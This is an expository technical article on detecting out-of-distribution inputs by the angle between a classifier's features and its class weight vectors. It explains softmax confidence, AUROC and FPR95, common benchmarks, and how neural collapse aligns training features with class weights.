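# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs by How Close Their Features Lie to Class Weight Vectors

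## Features, class weight vectors and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data a classifier was trained on. It is necessary because a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes. An image network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as one of those ten, since it has no output for "none of these". A separate score has to flag the photograph so that the system using the classifier can decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

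Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or outliers. In practice, researchers mostly use "outlier" more narrowly, to mean an input from a class absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, gives the example of a car image given to an animal classifier. By the same convention, a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution if dog is one of the training classes.

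A detector computes a score for each input, accepts the input as familiar if the score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise flags it as an outlier. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network without changing its weights. One group of post-hoc scores uses the network's last layer, which stores one weight vector per class. The feature vector, which the network computes just before this layer, tends to point along the predicted class's weight vector for familiar inputs and elsewhere for outliers. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) built a detector called NCI on this difference and attributed the difference to neural collapse, a regular pattern that features form during training.

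### From feature to logit

A typical classifier has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the input into a list of numbers, the feature h, which has 512 entries in the small image network ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. A single linear layer then turns h into one number per class, the logit:

logit of class c = w_c·h + b_c

Here w_c is the class weight vector and b_c is a constant called the bias. The dot product w_c·h multiplies the matching entries of w_c and h and adds up the results. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes. The largest probability is the softmax confidence.

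A dot product also has a geometric form, and the logit becomes

w_c·h + b_c = |w_c| |h| cos θ + b_c

where |w_c| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. A large logit can come from a close match in direction or simply from a long feature, and the number by itself does not show which. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, wrote the whole softmax in this form. Leaving biases aside, they observed that the length |h| multiplies every logit at once, so that a longer feature in the same direction always gives a more confident prediction.

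Angles depend on where one puts the origin. In a ResNet every entry of h is zero or positive, so all features sit in one corner of the space, and an angle measured from zero partly reflects what the features have in common. Liu and Qin therefore subtract the global mean μ_G, the average of all training features, and measure the angle between w_c and the centred feature h − μ_G. The classifier's decisions stay the same, as a line of algebra confirms:

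w_c·h + b_c = w_c·(h − μ_G) + (b_c + w_c·μ_G)

The last bracket does not depend on the input. It acts as a new bias, and every logit keeps its value.

### Decision regions

Class c scores higher than class j wherever (w_c − w_j)·h + (b_c − b_j) > 0. The features h that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The decision region of class c is the set of features for which c scores higher than every other class, so with C classes it is the intersection of C − 1 half-spaces. A half-space is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Intersections of convex sets are also convex, so each decision region is convex.

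The region of feature space assigned to each class is usually unbounded. Suppose that all weight vectors have the same length and no two are identical. Then w_c·w_c is larger than w_j·w_c for every other class j, so moving a feature in the direction of w_c raises the logit of c more than any other logit. If the feature keeps moving in that direction, it eventually enters the region of c and stays there. The assumption is close to what Pearce and colleagues measured in trained networks, where weight vectors had similar lengths and biases were small. A region can be bounded only if the weight vector of its class is a weighted average of the others.

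In a two-dimensional example, three classes have weight vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. All biases are zero and the global mean is at the origin, so the feature and the centred feature are the same. The classifier then assigns a feature to the first class if it lies within 60 degrees of the positive horizontal axis, however far it is from the origin. Training features may occupy only a small part of this infinite wedge.

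### Softmax confidence along a ray

Low confidence is the obvious sign that an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as a baseline score, and researchers still compare later detectors against it. The score can be badly off as a probability. Their classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%. But the score was still useful for ranking, since in about 90% of random pairs of a digit and a noise image, the digit scored higher.

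The ranking itself breaks down when features grow long. Fix a direction u in which class c has the largest dot product, and consider the feature tu for growing t. Dividing the softmax through by its largest term gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−t (w_c − w_j)·u + b_j − b_c))

with the sum over all classes j other than c. Since (w_c − w_j)·u is positive for each of them, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1. The angle between u and w_c affects only how fast this happens. In the three-class example, the feature (1, 1) gets a confidence of 61.6%, (2, 2) gets 77.5% and (4, 4) gets 92.7%, although all of them lie 45 degrees away from the weight vector of their class.

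Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a matching result for inputs. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. As an input is scaled up, it crosses finitely many pieces and then stays in the last one. There the logits change linearly with the scale, and the confidence tends to 1 for the reason just given. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear part on that piece.

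The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested whether this bound prevents high confidence. They took random noise images and multiplied them until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a change to the architecture can remove the effect. It adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate far from the data.

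### Three points in the plane

Three features from the wedge of the first class separate what confidence measures from what the angle measures.

| Point | Feature | Length | Largest logit | Softmax confidence | Cosine with weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.3) | 3.01 | 3 | 97.8% | 0.995 |
| B | (8, 8) | 11.31 | 8 | 99.4% | 0.707 |
| C | (0.4, 0.02) | 0.40 | 0.4 | 47.7% | 0.999 |

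Let A be a typical familiar input, and B and C two outliers. B has higher confidence than A because it is nearly four times as long, which outweighs its poor direction. Its cosine is well below A's, so a threshold of, say, 0.9 would flag it. C's direction is almost perfect, slightly better than A's, so no cosine threshold can reject C while accepting A. However, its short length and low confidence both mark it as unusual. Multiplying C by 7.5 would move it to (3, 0.15) and raise its confidence to 97.8% without changing its cosine.

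Pearce and colleagues doubt that real outliers often behave like B. They argue that stretching is the easiest way to make an outlier in two dimensions, but that brightening the pixels of a digit does not really make it an unfamiliar object. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five image collections and tested each network with the other four collections as outliers. On average, a softmax-based score ranked a familiar input above an outlier in 88.4% of pairs, and a score from a model of where the training features lie did so in 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap to outliers in the confident outer parts of the decision regions and to training images that are themselves ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where an outlier and a familiar input produce the same feature. This split depends on how well their model fits the training features, because any misfit also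 counts as overlap.

Overlap limits every score in this family, because no function of h can separate two inputs that have the same h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects in principle to scores built on features or logits, because they test whether the network's internal response is unusual, and an input from another distribution may well produce an ordinary response. The objection applies to scores based on the angle as much as to those based on confidence. An unusual direction is evidence of an outlier, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured.

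### AUROC and FPR95

Published comparisons mostly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose twenty ID images score 80, 81, 82 and so on up to 99, and five outliers score 30, 50, 80.5, 85.5 and 90.5. The outliers at 30 and 50 score below all twenty ID images, the one at 80.5 below nineteen, the one at 85.5 below fourteen and the one at 90.5 below nine. The ID image therefore scores higher in 82 of the 100 pairs of one ID image and one outlier, so the AUROC is 82%. A threshold of 81 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images (95%) and two of the five outliers, so FPR95 is 40%.

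If the two lowest ID images scored 20 and 21 instead, only five more pairs would be in the wrong order, and AUROC would slip to 77%. But the threshold would have to drop to 21 to keep nineteen ID images, so all five outliers would pass and FPR95 would jump to 100%. A few odd-looking ID images can therefore raise FPR95 sharply while barely changing AUROC.

Published FPR95 values also need care because papers define the measure differently. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive cases, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags while it catches 95% of the outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, so it is safer to compare across papers.

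### The usual test sets

To build a test, researchers take one image collection as in-distribution and draw outliers from others. Near-OOD sets closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD sets do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, classed outliers as near if they differed from the training images only in what they depicted, and as far if they also differed visibly in style. Zhang and colleagues kept a content-based rule for CIFAR-10 but found no clear way to apply it to the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K. They instead grouped the ImageNet outlier sets by how hard they were for existing detectors to identify, so near-OOD is harder there by construction.

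The table lists the datasets that recur most often, with the AUROC of plain softmax confidence on each. Liu and Qin report these AUROC values from OpenOOD's runs.

| Training data | Outliers | Group | What the outliers are | Softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | small photographs from 100 other classes | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | far | digits from house numbers | 91.5 |
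| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | near | 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | near | 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | far | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | far | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of surface pattern | 82.4 |

These values are specific to a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Hein and colleagues measured 85.0 for the same score against SVHN, using a less accurate CIFAR-10 network. Training choices alone can also shift results, so *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluates 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training.

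Some of the outlier sets also contain objects from the thousand ImageNet training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets and found such objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard sample, 25.6% of the Textures sample and 2.5% of the iNaturalist sample. This contamination penalises good networks. One photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, has oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as a missed outlier. A weaker one labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO in response and checked every image by hand, which makes it the most trustworthy near-OOD set in the table, though it is small.

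Detectors still perform poorly on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet's validation set, and the lowest FPR95 across 21 post-hoc detectors and eight networks was 64.4%. OpenOOD is still a common benchmark. *TriScore* (2026), for example, uses its framework to compare a new detector with 15 earlier ones, including NCI.

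## Neural collapse: why training features line up with their class weights

The angle between an input's features and a class weight vector can help detect unfamiliar inputs only if familiar inputs have features that point along that vector. Training tends to gather each class's features around the direction of its weight vector, even though correct classification only requires them to lie somewhere in the right decision region. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, documented this pattern in many image classifiers and named it neural collapse.

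### Training past zero error

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images, so they used only 600 per class for ImageNet. The networks minimised the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. They were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of images and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay also pulled all weights slightly towards zero at each step. Each type of network was trained with 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each other dataset, for a total of 480 training runs.

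Each run lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data, far longer than the network needed to classify its training images correctly. Papyan and colleagues call the period after that point the terminal phase of training, which they define as starting when training accuracy reaches 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet). The error rate can hardly fall further in this phase, but the loss can, because −log p_y stays above zero however confident the network becomes. The features and weights therefore keep moving, and in all 21 combinations of dataset and network family they moved towards the same simple arrangement.

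Test accuracy also rose between the point where training error first reached zero and the end of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions were DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet.

### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues describe the arrangement by four properties, NC1 to NC4. In the formulas, an arrow means convergence as training continues.

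NC1 is the collapse of each class to a point. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training features h, with c the class of each. Then

NC1: Σ_W → 0

Features of the same class become identical. Because all features can also grow or shrink together, Papyan and colleagues measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means.

NC2 describes where these points lie. The centred class means approach equal lengths and equal, maximal angles:

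NC2: |μ_c − μ_G| − |μ_j − μ_G| → 0 and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_j − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1) for all c ≠ j

This arrangement is the simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), and its pairwise cosine is the lowest possible. If C unit vectors all have cosine q with one another, their sum has squared length C + C(C − 1)q. A squared length cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(C − 1).

NC3, or self-duality, links the means to the last layer:

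NC3: w_c/|w_c| − (μ_c − μ_G)/|μ_c − μ_G| → 0

Each class weight vector ends up pointing in the same direction as its centred class mean. Liu and Qin use this class-by-class form. Papyan and colleagues compare the whole matrix of weight vectors with the matrix of centred means, so their form also requires the ratio of the weight vector's length to the centred mean's length to be the same for every class.

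NC4 concerns the predictions:

NC4: argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c |h − μ_c|

As training continues, the network ends up choosing the class whose mean feature vector is nearest to the input's features. Papyan and colleagues checked this on test images, and the share on which the network's choice differed from the nearest-mean class fell towards zero.

NC3 and NC4 follow from the first two properties if the last layer is the best linear classifier for its features. For cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues take "best" to mean the max-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vectors that still separate every training feature from each wrong class by a fixed amount. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on the last layer approaches this classifier when the features are fixed and separable. Once the features sit at the corners of a simplex, its weight vectors point at those corners,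 because a component in any other direction would add length without improving the separation.

### How the gradients produce alignment

This still leaves open why features collapse in the first place. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives most of the answer. For one training input with feature h, it is

∇_h L = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) w_c

where p_c is the softmax probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so the step is proportional to

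(1 − p_y) w_y − Σ p_c w_c

with the sum over the wrong classes. The first term pushes the feature towards its own weight vector. The second pushes it away from the other weight vectors, most strongly from those of classes that the network wrongly finds likely.

In a three-class example, the weight vectors are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), the biases are zero, and the feature (0, 1) belongs to the first class. The softmax probabilities are 26%, 63% and 11%, so the network picks the second class. A full step of (1.11, −0.45) moves the feature to (1.11, 0.55) and reduces its angle to the correct weight vector from 90 to 27 degrees.

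The sideways part of the step disappears as the arrangement becomes symmetric. If all wrong classes are equally likely and the weight vectors sum to zero, the step simplifies to (1 − p_y) · C/(C − 1) · w_y, which points exactly along w_y. The step shrinks as p_y approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so features keep moving towards their weight vectors even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

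The weight vectors move as well. Averaged over N training inputs, the gradient on w_c is

∇_{w_c} L = (1/N) Σ_i (p_{i,c} − y_{i,c}) h_i

A gradient descent step moves w_c, the weight vector for class c, towards the features of class c and away from features of other classes to which the model assigns some probability of being c. Features and weight vectors thus pull each other into alignment.

The loss alone gives neither of them a finite length to settle at, since making both longer always raises confidence. Weight decay stops this growth. Suppose, as a simplification, that the penalty is (λ_W/2)|w_c|² for each weight vector and (λ_H/2)|h_i|² for each feature. Training comes to rest when the penalties balance the loss:

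λ_W w_c = (1/N) Σ_i (y_{i,c} − p_{i,c}) h_i

λ_H h_i = (1/N) Σ_c (y_{i,c} − p_{i,c}) w_c

The second equation makes every training feature a linear combination of the weight vectors. The loss does not depend on any part of h perpendicular to all of them, so the penalty shrinks that part to zero. The equations also fix the lengths of the features relative to the weight vectors. Taking the dot product of the first equation with w_c and summing over classes gives the same right-hand side as taking the dot product of the second with h_i and summing over inputs, so λ_W Σ|w_c|² = λ_H Σ|h_i|². When each class has n training inputs, all weight vectors have the same length, and all features have the same length, |h|/|w| = √(λ_W/(n λ_H)).

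### The unconstrained-features model

This calculation uses the unconstrained-features model, which treats each feature as a free vector that training can move directly. In a real network, features move only when the weights of earlier layers change, and all inputs share those weights. The usual defence of the simplification is that a large network has enough parameters to put its training features almost anywhere.

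Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced the model and studied it with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. They started the features and weights at small random values and split these into an aligned part, in which each feature is a fixed multiple of its class weight vector and the weight vectors sum to zero, and a remainder. They proved that, in an approximation that holds near the start, the aligned part grows exponentially while the remainder stays below a fixed bound, so a random start becomes aligned early on. They also proved that gradient descent with very small steps preserves exact alignment once it holds, and then leads to full collapse unless the starting weights are degenerate.

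Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, treated cross-entropy with penalties on weights, features and biases. They assumed equal class sizes and at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Under these conditions, every global minimum has equal biases, weight vectors that form a simplex ETF, and features

h_i = √(λ_W/(n λ_H)) · w_c

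for every training input i of class c. This is exact alignment, with the length ratio derived above. If there are more dimensions than classes, they also proved that the loss has no other local minima. Every other point with zero gradient is a saddle with a downhill direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points.

The model leaves out the images. Its features exist only for the training inputs, so, as Mixon and colleagues point out, it cannot generalise to a test set. It therefore cannot predict where the feature of a new photograph will fall, whether that photograph is familiar or an outlier. It also penalises features directly, whereas in practice weight decay acts on the weights of the earlier layers. Zhu and colleagues argue that weight decay limits feature length indirectly, and in their experiments with ResNet-18 both kinds of penalty led to collapse.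 The networks collapsed even when the labels were random, so collapse on training data does not prove that a network has learned anything general about its classes.

Critics of the model also objected that its best solutions might differ from those of a full network, whose features depend on the data. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, largely answered this objection. They proved that the global minima of these networks approach full collapse as the number of layers grows, given balanced classes and certain normalisation layers. At these minima, the average cosine similarity between training features and their class weight vectors tends to 1. However, the theorem covers only global minima, which training may not reach.

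### From class means to single features

NC3 aligns weight vectors with class means, but a detector has to evaluate one feature at a time. Liu and Qin combine NC3 with NC1 in a four-step argument that connects individual features to the weight vectors.

1. Σ_W is an average of the matrices (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, none of which can cancel another, because each has a trace of |h − μ_c|², which is never negative. If the average tends to zero, so does h − μ_c for every training feature.
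2. Dividing by |μ_c − μ_G| gives (h − μ_G)/|μ_c − μ_G| − (μ_c − μ_G)/|μ_c − μ_G| → 0.
3. By NC3, the second fraction has the same limit as w_c/|w_c|.
4. By the triangle inequality, (h − μ_G)/|μ_c − μ_G| − w_c/|w_c| → 0.

Multiplying by |μ_c − μ_G| gives the result:

h − μ_G → λw_c, with λ = |μ_c − μ_G|/|w_c|

The cosine similarity between a centred training feature and its class weight vector therefore tends to 1. The proof does not use NC2, so features can line up with their weight vectors even if the classes are not evenly spaced. The argument also extends to incomplete collapse. For example, if a centred feature lies within 15 degrees of its centred class mean, and that mean lies within 10 degrees of w_c, the feature lies within 25 degrees of w_c.

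When features have no negative entries, their class means can form an ETF only after centring, which subtracts the global mean. The directions of an ETF are always more than 90 degrees apart, but vectors without negative entries are at most 90 degrees apart.

Suppose three fully collapsed classes have their features at (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The global mean is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), so the first centred feature is (4/3, −2/3, −2/3). A weight vector of (2, −1, −1) points in the same direction, so its cosine with the centred feature is 1. Its cosine with the raw feature is only 0.49, an angle of about 60 degrees. Without centring, a detector would therefore measure poor alignment even in a perfectly collapsed network.

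The bias terms adjust to this shift. Zhu and colleagues show that b_c can equal −w_c·μ_G, which makes the logit w_c·(h − μ_G). In real networks the best centre is less clear. *EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the global mean with a point computed from the last layer's weights and biases, at which the logits are approximately zero. Under neural collapse, the difference between the two points is approximately perpendicular to the space that the centred features span. The paper's detector uses the angle between a feature and that space, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Across three ImageNet models and four outlier sets, its average AUROC was 92.7 with the computed point and 90.4 with the global mean.

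### Decision regions as cones

Full collapse also fixes the shape of the decision regions. Assume that the weight vectors form an exact ETF with common length r, and that b_c + w_c·μ_G has the same value for every class. Write u = h − μ_G for the centred feature. Class c then beats class j when

(w_c − w_j)·u > 0

Multiplying u by a positive number does not change the sign, so the region of class c is a cone with its apex at the global mean. The weight vector w_c is the cone's axis because the other classes are arranged symmetrically around it.

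The distance from the axis to the nearest boundary follows from the ETF angles. The boundary between c and j is the plane perpendicular to w_c − w_j. If φ is the angle between w_c and this plane, then sin φ is the cosine between w_c and w_c − w_j. Using w_c·w_j = −r²/(C − 1),

w_c·(w_c − w_j) = r² C/(C − 1)

|w_c − w_j|² = 2r² C/(C − 1)

Dividing the first by r|w_c − w_j| gives sin φ = √(C/(2(C − 1))), and hence

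cos φ = √((C − 2)/(2(C − 1)))

This is half the angle between two weight vectors. It is 60 degrees for three classes and approaches 45 degrees as the number of classes grows.

| Classes | Angle between weight vectors | Axis to nearest boundary | Axis to farthest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 96.4° | 48.2° | 83.6° |
| 100 | 90.6° | 45.3° | 89.4° |
| 1,000 | 90.06° | 45.03° | 89.94° |

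With more than three classes, the cone has flat sides that meet in edges, like a pyramid. The edges farthest from w_c point along −w_j for the other classes j, where all classes except j tie. The cosine between such an edge and w_c is 1/(C − 1), which gives the last column.

These angles apply within the space that the weight vectors span, which has C − 1 dimensions. A ten-class ResNet-18 has 512 feature dimensions, so 503 of them lie outside that space. Moving a feature in any of these directions changes no logit but increases its angle to w_c, up to 90 degrees. The network can therefore assign a feature to class c at almost any angle below 90 degrees, while its training features all have angles near zero. An angle score relies on outliers having larger angles than training features. Whether they do depends on how the earlier layers respond to them, which the geometry of the last layer does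 not determine.

### Collapse on new images

The familiar inputs a detector meets in use are new images, whose features collapse less than those of training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested this on five of the datasets that Papyan and colleagues used. They divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the spread between class means. The ratio usually fell close to zero on training images, though it remained noticeable for some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. It never became negligible on test images.

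Full collapse on test images is implausible. If the feature of every new image landed on the point of its correct class, a network trained on ten examples would classify as well as any classifier could. Hui and colleagues also tried a weaker definition, which allows a test feature to land on the point of the wrong class, and found no collapse under it either.

As Hui and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread of test features fell and that of training features rose, bringing the two closer together. They measured only NC1, so their results do not show directly how far test features lie from the weight vectors. But the results do rule out treating a cosine of 1 as the normal value for a familiar input. A detector therefore has to set its threshold on held-out images, and it succeeds to the extent that outliers are less aligned with the weight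 vectors than those images are.

ImageNet classifiers in ordinary use are further from collapse than those of Papyan and colleagues, which were trained on only 600 images per class and fitted nearly all of them. Liu and Qin found weaker clustering in a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 than in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and neither network had collapsed completely. They argue that a detector needs only the tendency towards collapse, which appears early in training.

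### Unequal class sizes

The symmetric arrangement also depends on classes of equal size. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) examines training sets in which some classes have many more examples than others. It uses a version of the unconstrained-features model that caps the average squared length of weights and features. As the ratio between large and small classes grows, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together. Above a finite ratio, these vectors merge into one, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The network then gives all the small classes equal probability, whatever the input.

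Large classes dominate the total loss, so the best solution spreads their weight vectors apart and moves the small classes' vectors closer together. Fang and colleagues first found this effect by solving the model numerically, then looked for it in VGG and ResNet networks trained on unbalanced versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The small classes' weight vectors merged in these networks too, and for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 the model closely predicted the imbalance ratio at which they merged. In the model, tighter caps on length lower this threshold, so stronger weight decay should make the vectors merge at a lower ratio.

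Even a milder imbalance distorts the cones. If two small classes have equal biases and weight vectors of equal length only 40 degrees apart, the boundary between them lies 20 degrees from each vector. A single cosine threshold for all classes then applies to regions of very different widths. Features may still line up with their weight vectors, because each class still collapses to its mean in Fang and colleagues' model. But when the weight vectors of several small classes have merged, a small angle to the merged vector shows only that the input resembles one of those classes.

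### Optimiser and weight decay

Weight decay on the last layer alone is not enough to produce alignment. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that a network can then shrink its weight vectors and lengthen its features by the same factor, which lowers the penalty without changing the logits. The loss can therefore approach zero without collapse. Penalising the features and biases as well prevents this.

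Alignment can also arise without weight decay, at least in simple cases. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves this for small networks trained on well-separated data from a small initialization, as training time goes to infinity. The weights grow without bound, but their directions converge to a max-margin solution in which features and last-layer weights align.

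Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* that weight decay was necessary for neural collapse in training of realistic length, and that how the optimiser applied it also mattered. They trained more than 3,900 small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Their analysis starts from the sum of all class weight vectors. Centred class means sum to zero when classes are equally large, so under NC2 and NC3 the weight vectors must too. The cross-entropy gradients on the weight vectors also sum to zero, since Σ(p_c − y_c) = 0. Under SGD the loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially.

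Adam and AdamW, two popular alternatives to SGD, rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which disrupts this cancellation. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. For simplified versions of both, Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum still goes to zero under Adam if the learning rate falls to zero, but settles at a positive value under AdamW. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, their measure of misalignment between weight vectors and class means fell from its starting value by 75% under SGD, 80% under Adam and only 45% under AdamW.

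SGD with separate weight decay also aligned poorly, with a drop of only 44%, although the theorem guarantees that the sum of its weight vectors eventually goes to zero. One likely reason is momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones. When weight decay is part of the gradient, momentum accumulates it, so the decay is stronger at the same nominal setting. This may explain part of the difference. These results matter for transformers, which developers usually train with AdamW, but Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used only small convolutional networks.

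Because the degree of collapse varies so much, measuring it can help a developer choose a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, computed eight measures of collapse for convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image datasets. Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better in networks that were more collapsed and better aligned with their weights, while scores based on gradients or the overall shape of the feature cloud did better in less collapsed networks. A developer can compute all eight measures from the training data and the trained network, without any examples of outliers.

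## Where the features of outliers fall, and how training changes it

Neural collapse leaves open where the features of outliers fall. Researchers have measured this directly and offered several explanations for what they found.

### A random direction as the baseline

Suppose an outlier's centred feature points in a random direction. Its cosine with a fixed weight vector then has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D, where D is the number of feature dimensions. For a ResNet-18, which has 512, the standard deviation is 0.044. With ten classes, the largest cosine averages 1.54 standard deviations if the cosines are independent and 1.62 if the weight vectors form an ETF. Both values are about 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees. The average is also about 0.07 for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 dimensions and a thousand classes, because the smaller spread of each cosine offsets the larger number of classes.

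Fewer than one random direction in 30,000 has a cosine of 0.2 or more with any of the ten weight vectors. Ignoring biases, every direction still falls in some class's decision region, so nearly all the directions in each region are almost perpendicular to that class's weight vector.

Most of this effect comes from the 503 dimensions that don't affect the classifier's output. For a random direction inside the nine-dimensional space of the weight vectors, the largest cosine with any weight vector averages about 0.56, an angle of 56 degrees. Outliers can stand out by angle mainly because their features have components outside this space. If a network suppressed those components, outliers would be much harder to detect by angle.

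The features of real outliers do not point in random directions, because the same filters process every image and outliers share parts with the training images. A photograph of a house number, for example, shares edges, corners and patches of colour with photographs of trucks. Units that respond to these parts pull the feature towards the classes associated with those parts. In an extreme case, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, including ankle boots, and then tested it on handwritten digits. The network consistently gave the digits the same features as ankle boots and labelled them as boots with high confidence.

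### Evenly spaced weights and selective layers

Such failures are the exception in the usual tests, and Pearce and colleagues name two tendencies of trained networks that help prevent them. One is to space the weight vectors evenly. To test its effect, they trained a small convolutional network with 16 features on three classes of digit, with its last layer frozen in various arrangements. The network reached about 99.5% accuracy with every arrangement. But softmax confidence separated the digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing well only when the frozen weight vectors were evenly spaced, or when the last layer was trained too.

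Spacing matters because, when the weight vectors are unevenly spaced, a feature can turn away from its nearest weight vector and still gain confidence. Suppose the weight vectors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature (1, 0) lies exactly along the third and gets a confidence of 67%. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44), which has almost the same length, lowers its largest cosine to 0.90 but raises its confidence to 70%, because the feature has moved away from the first weight vector. Pearce and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for two or three classes with evenly spaced weight vectors. They extend the argument to large numbers of classes by treating the weight vectors as perpendicular.

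The other tendency is that layers select. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the pattern in its weights, and training tunes those patterns to whatever distinguishes the training classes. An outlier usually lacks these patterns or has them in unfamiliar combinations. A lack of them makes the feature shorter, and an odd combination turns it away from the weight vectors. Pearce and colleagues condense both effects into an approximate formula for C classes:

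confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (C − 1) exp(−|h| (cos θ + 1/(C − 1))))

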